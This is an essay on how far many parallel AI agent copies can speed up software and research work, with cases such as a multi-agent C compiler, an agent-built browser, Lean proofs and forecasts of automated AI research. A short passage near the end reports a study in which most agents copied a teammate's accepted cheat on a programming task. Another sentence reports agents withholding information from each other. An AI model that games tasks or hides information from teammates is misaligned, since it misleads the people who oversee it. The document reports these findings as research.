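These experiments lasted minutes or hours and used projects that one agent could finish. Some companies have tried projects that would take a single agent months. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which one of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini, describes getting 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C. He aimed for a compiler that could build Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code.

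The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no manager. Each worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder, and other agents then had to pick a different task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session with no memory of the old one started on another task. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents relied on them to tell what still needed fixing.

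At first the work was easy to divide, because the project had hundreds of separate tests and each agent could choose a failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different small program. The agents then tried to compile Linux, which either worked or didn't, so all 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini wrote that having 16 agents did not help, because each was stuck on the same task.

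He solved the problem with GCC, an established C compiler he trusted. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, an agent could compile more of them with GCC until it found the file responsible. The agents could now look for different faults in different files. They needed another technique to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

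Before this change, debugging Linux was sequential in the way Brooks described, since each fault hid the next. Suppose there are 20 such faults and each takes a day to fix. Sixteen agents need 20 days, as long as one agent would. If each agent can test its own files, and the faults are in different files, they need only two days. The compiler and its faults are the same in both cases, but the second method of finding the faults has a much shorter chain of dependent steps.

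Carlini had to build this method for the agents, which apparently did not come up with it themselves. It also required a compiler that already worked. A team writing a new kind of program usually has no finished version to compare it with.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor. It can also compile and run the game *Doom*.

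The compiler also has serious defects. The start-up code for one type of processor has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version takes up more than 60, so the compiler hands that part to GCC. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and could not, so he thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

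Nobody timed a single agent on the same project, so we can't calculate a speed-up. If all 16 agents ran throughout, they did 32 agent-weeks of work in two weeks, but some of that went into fixing the same fault 16 times. The late trouble with new features matters more to anyone who wants to use larger teams. If nearly every change breaks something else, the remaining work no longer divides well, and more agents may only produce more breakages.

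### Hundreds of agents write a browser

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had run a much larger project a month earlier, in which agents wrote a web browser called FastRender. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, describes the project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. He first gave all the agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could change it at once. Some agents held the lock for too long, and others failed to release it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

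Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of two to three for twenty workers when the serial fraction is between 30% and 47%. At those fractions, no number of agents could do more than about 3.4 times the work of one. Adding another hundred agents would have been almost useless until Lin got rid of the queue. Carlini's locks caused less trouble, probably because each covered a single task and an agent that found a task taken could immediately start on another.

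Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if someone else had altered the file in the meantime. This removed the queue, but the agents began to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for getting a whole feature to work.

The arrangement that succeeded had separate roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker carried out one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Lin also tried an agent that checked the other agents' work and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it delayed them more than it helped.

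With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on the browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports from an interview with Lin that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, around 300 on each large computer. Most of the agents' changes did not conflict, because the planners had divided the work into parts that rarely overlapped.

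Lin also let the agents save code that contained small errors. If every change had needed to leave the whole program working, the agents would have had to wait for each other to check it. Other agents usually fixed the errors within a few changes, so the number of errors stayed about the same. Companies could not release software to the public in that state, but they could use the same approach between releases.

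Some agents avoided waiting by using code from elsewhere. One needed a working JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the programs on web pages, while other agents were still writing one. It brought in an existing engine, QuickJS, as a temporary substitute. The agents also borrowed a library that arranges the elements of a page, although Lin had wanted them to write the browser from scratch and later blamed his instructions for not being specific enough. Borrowing code shortens a chain of steps only if someone has already written the code that is needed.

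The browser could display GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, but rather slowly and with JavaScript turned off because the agents hadn't finished it. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", and that one of the company's engineers would not delete Chrome to use it. Lin told Willison that he wanted to find out how large numbers of agents behave and had never meant the browser to compete with ordinary ones.

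It is hard to say how much the last thousand agents added. The browser project has nearly 30,000 saved changes, or fewer than 200 an hour over a week, although Lin believed the agents made thousands an hour at the peak. Carlini's 16 agents produced about 3,100 lines each per week. If Cursor had 2,000 agents running all week, they produced about 500 lines each. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, the two teams used different models, and Cursor may have had fewer agents running for most of the week. Still, nothing suggests that output grew in proportion to the number of agents.

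Lin put the total for Cursor's experiments at trillions of tokens but gave no price. At the time of the interview, one group of about 120 agents working only on how pages look had been running for 46 hours and had read about 12.9 billion tokens and written 514 million. That is roughly four to six times as many tokens as Carlini's whole project used.

Both projects had detailed public specifications to work from, which most new software lacks. Committees had spent decades writing the ones for web pages, and Lin gave these to the agents. C has a published standard, as well as large sets of tests and several finished compilers. In Brooks's terms, the architects had already decided almost everything that the user sees, and the agents only had to build it. A project whose designers don't yet know what they want would be a harder test.

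### Proofs that a computer can check in pieces

The largest projects of late 2026 were in mathematics and used newer models. In early August, a small team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, but mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years because it has to include every step that people leave out as obvious and all the earlier mathematics the proof relies on.

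The agents took 11 days, and Anthropic reported that they wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 theorems along the way. According to a more detailed account from Anthropic, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents stated the intermediate theorems, checked each other's statements and proved them.

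Lean makes this kind of work unusually easy to divide. An agent can state a theorem and leave the proof blank, and other agents can use the theorem immediately. Suppose theorem A relies on B, and B relies on C. Once all three are stated, three agents can prove them at the same time, although a reader would have to follow them in order. The computer checks each proof separately, so no agent has to trust another's work or understand the whole argument.

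The work on A may be wasted if B turns out to be false, and Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. It is therefore important for agents to check each other's statements before anyone spends much time on the proofs. This seems to have worked well here, because the final proof uses 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems, or about 97%, although this doesn't count attempts that the agents gave up before proving anything.

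People had already done the hardest sequential part, as they had for the compiler and the browser. Mathematicians had taken more than 350 years to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the agents had a rough outline of the intermediate results they would need.

The Riemann hypothesis had no known proof to follow. It concerns how closely the prime numbers keep to their average spacing, and it is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about those zeros while trying. In the first of two long sessions, Claude came up with 650 ideas, all of which failed. In the second, it coordinated about 60 other agents. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens and led to a paper of about 35 pages. Most of the effort went into finding an approach that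 worked, as one would expect when nobody knows the steps beforehand.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. He was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November.

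Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison from *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge's work sounds more like one long line of thought than a job for many workers, and it resembles the Polymath project on prime gaps, in which individuals found the better method. But it isn't clear how many copies of Claude took part or how they divided the work, so we can't infer from the proof how much a larger team would have helped.

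Checking the proof, however, could be divided. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean without a version for human readers, because one would have run to more than 250,000 pages. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. No person could have read it in that time, but a computer can check one theorem after another, or many at once, without following the overall argument.

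People still want to understand a proof that AI produces. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

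## Which of Brooks's costs do copies of one fast model avoid?

A company that adds AI agents to a project can use copies of the model already working on it. Each copy has the same skills as the others and can start with the same information. Using copies reduces the effort spent on training, communication and dividing the work again, though by very different amounts. Adding copies doesn't shorten a series of steps that must be done in order, but a model can complete each step much faster than a person.

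### Training

In Brooks's example of a 12 man-month task, two recruits and their teacher spent a month on training. If the recruits had been copies of the teacher, all five workers could have started immediately on the remaining 9 man-months of work and finished in 1.8 months, just before the original deadline.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell expects a large one-time gain of this kind when AI takes over research. New instances of a model can start with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same context. They don't need years of education.

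Giving many copies the same briefing is also cheap. One agent can write it once for all of them. When a model reads the briefing, the computer can store the intermediate results, and other copies can load those instead of processing the text again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a price of $10 per million tokens read, with a 98% discount for text already processed. A 100,000-token briefing for 1,000 copies would cost about $20 with the discount, instead of $1,000.

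But someone has to write the briefing and keep it up to date. The agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler began every session with an empty context, and Carlini found that they spent significant time orienting themselves, especially on a large project. He told them to keep detailed notes on the state of the work for later sessions. A human programmer who joins a project still knows it months later, but each new session had to learn it again. Carlini's project had nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so each of the 16 places on the team went to a newcomer about nine times a day.

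Copies can take in a lot at once. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can hold a million tokens in its context, or about 1,500 pages. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, cites an OpenAI test in which the model scored 96.3% at finding items planted in texts of half a million to a million tokens. Finding a planted item is easier than noticing that a change in one part of a program will break another, so the score probably overstates how well the model understands a project of that length. Big projects also produce more than 1,500 pages. The OS/360 workbook changed by about 150 pages a day, so the model's context would have held about ten days of changes.

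Agents also fill part of the space before the project begins. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report a median length of about 96,000 tokens across about 432,000 requests from coding agents. Many sessions started with more than 100,000 tokens because agents need instructions and descriptions of their tools.

### Communication

A shared log can replace many conversations between agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, but with a log each agent only has to record its findings once.

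Reading each other's work is harder to avoid. If each of the thousand agents writes 50 tokens a second, together they would fill a million-token context in 20 seconds. Ten agents would take more than half an hour. The thousand could also take half an hour if they summarised their work at a hundredth of its length, but a summary leaves out whatever its writer thinks is unimportant, and the writer may misjudge this, as Brooks's programmer did when slowing down a rarely used function.

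Agents therefore still have to work without knowing most of what the others are doing, which wastes effort. Carlini's agents often reimplemented features the compiler already had, so he gave one agent the job of finding and merging duplicates.

Unlike a person, an agent that has spent hours on a problem can pass its entire context to a hundred new copies without losing anything. But many agents can't pass their full contexts back to one copy in the same way. If ten agents have each filled 200,000 tokens of context, a copy with room for a million can't take in all two million, so combining their results requires summarizing them or choosing what to leave out.

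### Dividing the work again

An agent can draw up a new division of the work in minutes, and nobody has to persuade copies to hand over half-finished jobs. A manager can also start a hundred copies for a stage of work that divides well and stop them when it ends, which is hardly possible with employees. The copies still have to rework and retest whatever doesn't fit the new division.

Even so, a manager can add copies later than people, because copies need little training and dividing the work again takes less effort. In the earlier example of six people and two recruits, the recruits had to join at least four months before the end to avoid delaying the project. If they needed no training and nothing else changed, they could join 20 days before the end. If dividing the work again also took a tenth of the effort, they could join two days before the end. These figures are invented, like those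 in the original example, and they assume that eight workers can share whatever work is left. But they suggest that Brooks's law in its original wording, about late additions, applies much less to copies than to people.

### What sets a model's speed?

When the remaining work is one long chain, and nobody finds a shorter method, the finishing date depends on the model's serial speed.

The chips running a model have to read its weights from memory to write each token. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one chip would take about 42 milliseconds to read the weights. At that rate it could write at most 24 tokens a second, even if the arithmetic took no time.

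Splitting the weights among several chips makes the reading faster, but then the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the result:

time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + M/N

Here N is the number of chips, M is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges in each layer, and h is the time a message takes to travel between neighbouring chips, about a millionth of a second. The next table applies the formula to the 70-billion-weight model, which has 80 layers and four exchanges in each.

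| Chips | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Exchanging results (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 90 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 169 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

A hundred chips run the model more slowly than 25, so Brooks's fourth curve, on which extra workers eventually delay the job, also applies to the chips running a single model. The formula is crude, and large groups of chips can reduce the slowdown by passing messages in a tree pattern, but its results are reasonably close to speeds seen in practice. The fastest supplier Erdil cites for a model of this size on Nvidia's chips reached about 150 tokens a second.

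Designers can also shorten the model's chain. A layer normally has two parts that run one after the other, but some models run both at the same time, which cuts the exchanges from four to two. In the formula, that would raise the highest possible speed from about 236 tokens a second to about 364.

Cerebras, which makes chips for running AI models quickly, avoids much of the problem by keeping the memory next to the processors (Cerebras 2026). Manufacturers usually cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip. This chip has 44 gigabytes of memory, which it can read thousands of times faster than an H100 can read its own. Large models still need several wafers, each holding some of the layers.

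### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Once a chip has fetched some of the weights, it can use them for many copies before fetching more. An H100 can do the arithmetic for about 300 copies in the time it takes to read the weights once, so companies serve many requests together.

Suppose a company has 100 such chips. In groups of four, they could run 7,500 copies of the model above at 90 tokens a second each, for a total of 675,000 tokens a second. In groups of 25, they could run 1,200 copies at 236 tokens a second each, for a total of about 283,000. Making each copy 2.6 times as fast therefore cuts total output by more than half. Real systems run fewer copies than this, because each copy's context also takes up memory and reading time. Xie and colleagues compare the two options to a bus and a Ferrari, and say the main way to move between them is to change how many requests are served together.

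Anthropic charges extra for a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster. On Claude Fable 5.2 it costs $80 per million tokens written, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1 at the standard speed. In April 2026, Xie and colleagues spent 80% of their AI budget on the fast mode of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at six times the standard price, mainly so that their engineers would not have to wait. That fast mode originally wrote more than 100 tokens a second, but by May they were getting about 70, compared with 40 at the standard speed. Anthropic recommends the standard speed for long tasks that agents do alone.

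### How does that compare with a person?

An adult typically reads about 240 words a minute, speaks about 150 and types about 40. Three English words make roughly four tokens, so one table can show both human and model speeds. The speeds for GPT-6 Astra come from *GPT-6 Astra* by Artificial Analysis, a testing company that is also the source for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafers, and Digital Today reports a measurement of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, on the same kind of hardware.

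| Who or what | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- |
| Person typing | 0.9 |
| Person speaking | 3.3 |
| Person reading | 5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 |

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 55 times as fast as a person types and 15 times as fast as a person speaks. At 750 tokens a second, it writes more than 200 times as fast as a person speaks.

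Models read faster still, because they can process all the tokens of a text at once. Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to read 10,000 tokens and write a 500-token answer. A person would need about half an hour just to read the input. However, paying for speed doesn't always make reading faster. Anthropic notes that its fast mode mainly speeds up writing, not the wait before the first token, so it helps an agent less while the agent is still learning about a project.

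Thinking speed is much harder to compare, because nobody knows how many tokens a second of human thought corresponds to. People may think faster than they speak, and an expert may see in a moment what a model needs several thousand tokens to work out. A model that writes fifty times as fast as a person may therefore solve problems only five times as fast. It may also solve them more than fifty times as fast, because it never has to look anything up. The factor of fifty in the next example is an assumed round number.

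### The 1,000-hour project with fast copies

The 1,000-hour project described earlier had a 100-hour chain of steps and 900 hours of small steps that workers could take in any order. Suppose the chain consists of 80 hours of thought and 20 hours of waiting for tests, and the other 900 hours are all thought. The table shows the longest each team could take if coordination takes no time and no one is idle when there is work they could do.

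| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Thought in the chain (hours) | Waiting for tests (hours) | Everything else (hours) | Total (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.9 | 100.9 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.6 | 20 | 18 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.6 | 20 | 1.8 | 23.4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.6 | 20 | 0.02 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 20.2 |

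A thousand copies at human speed need about 101 hours, while ten copies at fifty times human speed need about 23. The ten finish more than four times sooner, even though together they do half as much thinking per hour. Even one fast copy finishes sooner than the thousand slow ones, and it has nobody to coordinate with. Counting time spent on coordination would widen the gap.

On a project with a shorter chain of dependent steps, the thousand could finish sooner. If all 1,000 hours of thought were independent, the thousand would take one hour and the ten fast copies would take two.

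The project would take at least 20 hours however fast the copies worked, because the tests take that long. Doubling the speed of the ten fast copies again would save 1.7 hours, while halving the length of the tests would save 10 hours.

Measurements of real tasks show the same pattern on a smaller scale. OpenAI puts Ultrafast mode at up to 14 times the standard speed, but in Cerebras's own tests whole tasks finished only 5.6 times faster for office work in fields such as law and finance, and 6.9 times faster for difficult exam questions. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time on the office tasks, and 8% on the exam questions, went to steps that faster chips did not speed up. An infinitely fast model would then finish these tasks only about 9 and 13 times faster, respectively. The true shares are lower if the model often ran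 below its top speed.

### Which waits can better tools shorten?

Some waits are long because nobody had a reason to shorten them. Carlini's agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he gave them an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so that the agent could tell when it had broken something, but differed from the other agents' samples. Running only a sample can miss failures. With 16 agents and 10% samples, a given test has about an 81% chance of being in at least one agent's sample. OpenAI sped up the software its agents use to operate a computer. Together with a more efficient model, this made tasks on one set of web pages finish 1.9 times faster.

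The time spent waiting also depends on what the tests are for. Suppose the project's 20 hours of waiting are twenty one-hour tests, each preceded by four hours of human thought. A copy at fifty times human speed thinks for about five minutes and then waits an hour. If nine out of ten tests pass, the copy could assume each one will pass, start on the next without waiting, and discard the later work whenever a test fails. About two failures would each add roughly an hour, and all twenty tests would take about five hours instead of 21.6. The copy would need about a dozen test machines running at once.

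That trick works when a test usually confirms what the agent expected, but not when the agent can't predict the result, as with a measurement that determines what to build next.

A simulation can sometimes replace the experiment. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. But someone has to build the simulator and check it against the real factory, which takes time. The simulator will also be least reliable for the designs that differ most from anything the factory has tried.

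Other waits will not shrink much. Moderna, for example, had to spend two months watching its vaccine volunteers for side effects. Regulators might one day accept a shorter wait if simulations of the human body improve.

Copies also have to wait for people. Ten copies that each write 50 tokens a second together produce text more than 90 times as fast as one person can read it. If a person has to approve each step, the project runs at that person's speed, so the manager has to decide which steps need approval.

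OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. It expects Ultrafast mode to allow several rounds in a working day. That will happen if the model's own work takes up most of the night, but if most of the night goes to training other models, a faster agent would mainly spend more of its time waiting.

### Patel's fully automated firms

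The best-known case for what copies could do together is *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a company in which AI does every job at least as well as people can. He thinks most forecasters pay too much attention to how clever each model will be and too little to the fact that companies can copy models.

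In a company staffed by copies of an AI model, hiring and training hardly matter. Once the company has one AI engineer as good as the best at Google, each additional one costs only the computing power to run it. It can also copy whole teams whose members already work well together and assign them to a thousand projects.

Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing, but copies of an AI version of him could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to its code. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialised copies and take in what they learned through summaries, direct exchanges of the models' internal numbers, or changes to its own weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

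If a company could copy the surgeon in Brooks's surgical team and have the copies write every part, a large project might keep its conceptual integrity without being limited to the work one person has time to do.

Patel put the chance that the essay roughly describes such firms at 25%, and the part about merging looks the most doubtful. Companies can already copy a model and its context, but combining what thousands of copies have learned into one model, without losing most of it, is harder. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from millions of drivers, but those drivers all do much the same thing, while a negotiation in one department and a design decision in another have little in common to learn from. Patel also mentions an advantage of keeping communication in tokens, which is that having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters.

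The time available also limits how much thinking the mega-Sundar can do. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on it and getting millions of hours of strategic planning. A single copy that thinks at fifty times human speed without a break gets about 440,000 hours in a year. Reaching millions would require either a faster model or many parallel lines of thought, which would make it easier to compare a thousand strategies than to develop one very deeply.

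Patel accepts that a firm's plans need an outside check, and that profits and losses provide it in a market economy. Customers may take a year to show whether a product was a good idea. The mega-Sundar could simulate their reactions, as in Patel's example of spending five minutes testing 1,000 alternatives to buying eBay. But if the simulation is wrong about how regulators behave, all 1,000 results could be wrong in the same way.

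Patel argues that copies would not put their own interests ahead of the company's, as employees often do. But in experiments by Yadav and colleagues, agents running on the same model often withheld information from each other. Patel does expect conflict between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

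Trammell agrees that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, but adds that "a large jump is not the same as an infinite ceiling". At any given time, a company's parallelization technology (its tools and methods for using many researchers at once) can handle only a limited number of researchers. Raising that limit is itself a research problem with steps that must be done in order.

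### Costs that copies add

People who join a project bring different training and experience, and some notice what others have missed. Copies bring much less variety, so a large team of them can have an effective size of only one or two. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

The loss matters most when copies check each other's work. Suppose a program has 100 faults and a reviewer finds 80 of them. A second reviewer who is just as good but makes different mistakes finds 16 of the remaining 20. A second reviewer who overlooks the same faults as the first finds none, and adding more reviewers like that doesn't help. Tests and proof checkers don't share the model's blind spots, so a team of copies depends on them more than a team of people does.

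The shared log that makes communication easy can also spread bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, although Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. People also copy their colleagues' shortcuts, but a company rarely has a thousand employees reading the same file within a minute.

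A company could make its copies less alike. Trammell expects that further training will eventually allow teams of AI models to differ more in how they think than people do. But the more the copies differ, the less a manager can assume that each knows what the others know, so some of the training and explaining that Brooks worried about would be needed again.

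## How would limits on parallel work affect automated AI research?

AI companies already use agents for much of their own research. If agents could do all of it, they might find algorithms that let a company run more agents on the same chips, and those agents could look for still better algorithms. AI progress that keeps accelerating this way, without more chips or human staff, is called a software intelligence explosion. Whether one could happen depends partly on how much each new batch of agents speeds up the research.

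### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback from automating AI research could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Arguments of this kind usually start from Jones's equation, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β) × I^λ. A is the quality of the algorithms and I is the number of researchers. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, I grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

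The GATE model's values for software, a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, just meet this condition. Each doubling of algorithm quality would take about 5% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years. With a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.64, which have the same ratio, the total would be less than five years. Some limit that the equation leaves out would stop the process before then.

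Other models give similar results. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

It is unclear whether the condition holds, though. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that a ratio that must be above 1 for an explosion is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. AI must also become able to do new kinds of research task fast enough, which seemed more likely. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports almost no evidence on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, which is one of the quantities in its own version of the condition.

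### Trammell's ceiling

All these models assume that more researchers always help. In Trammell's example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. But if 100 engineers could do it in a year and λ is 0.5, Jones's equation implies that about 276 billion could do it in ten minutes, since a year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods.

Trammell proposed in July 2026 that the useful amount of research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the parallelization technology needed to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A simple model replaces I in Jones's equation with the smaller of I and P, where P is the number of researchers that current tools can put to use. If a laboratory can use 10,000 researchers and has a million copies, 990,000 of them add nothing until its tools improve. Trammell counts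 Anthropic's software for running agent teams as one such tool.

The outcome then depends on how fast P grows. Trammell describes three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard result holds.
2. If it improves somewhat more slowly, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough to keep growth steady, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

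The next table illustrates these with the GATE values. It assumes that the number of copies doubles whenever algorithm quality doubles, and that P is the scarcer input whenever it grows more slowly.

| Rise in P when algorithm quality doubles | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% less | 1 |
| 87% | 3% less | 2 |
| 74% | the same | 3 |
| 52% | 6% more | progress slows down |

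A modest difference in how quickly coordination tools improve therefore makes the difference between an explosion and steady growth. We can't tell which row applies from evidence that algorithms have improved faster than research inputs, which is the usual argument for expecting an explosion. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to use them, so history provides little evidence about what happens when researchers suddenly become abundant.

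Two bottlenecks could keep P low in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run much shorter. The other is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap and learn from each other's results. They also couldn't test every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters could take 2 to the power of 10 trillion forms, far too many to store or test.

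A strict ceiling is probably too simple. Under Amdahl's law, for example, extra workers help less and less as the speed-up approaches its limit, but they don't suddenly become useless. AI systems that could exchange their internal states directly might also remove much of the coordination bottleneck, leaving the depth of experiments as the main constraint. The argument also covers only growth that comes from research, and robots that build more robots could make an economy grow very fast without new ideas.

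Trammell claims only that nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, not that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The period is fixed because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, which could be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly repeat work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

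His underlying paper also suggests studying improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If each one works equally well without the others, people could have found them all at the same time, but if many work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, compares three imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a large AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its staff. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 automated researchers, each as good as the best people and fifty times as fast. All three use the same total computing, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chip.

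| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical for a leading AI company | A few of the best, many typical | All among the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

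Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done in its week than NormalCorp does in a year. The authors guessed that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. They argued that AutomatedCorp should be ahead of NormalCorp by at least as much, and their best guess was about twenty times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would make far less progress but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

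The staff numbers differ by a factor of five in one direction and fifty in the other because the authors expected extra workers to help less as a company grows. With a λ of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, each step gives about a threefold gain.

Several readers thought the comparison was lopsided for other reasons. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary training run. One reader argued that AI companies have adapted their methods to their current ratio of people to chips, so a company dropped into SlowCorp's position would do badly. A company that had always worked that way would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. This seems the most damaging objection, because the estimate for AutomatedCorp depends on the guess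 about SlowCorp.

Another reader thought that the number of experiments on models near the size of the largest ones might limit progress. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, might never have led to today's reasoning models. AutomatedCorp couldn't run more of these large experiments, because it has no more computing power than NormalCorp. One of the authors replied that it could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. This would reduce training computation by perhaps a thousandfold, which the author estimated was equivalent to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Some methods, such as the transformer, have also carried over to much larger models.

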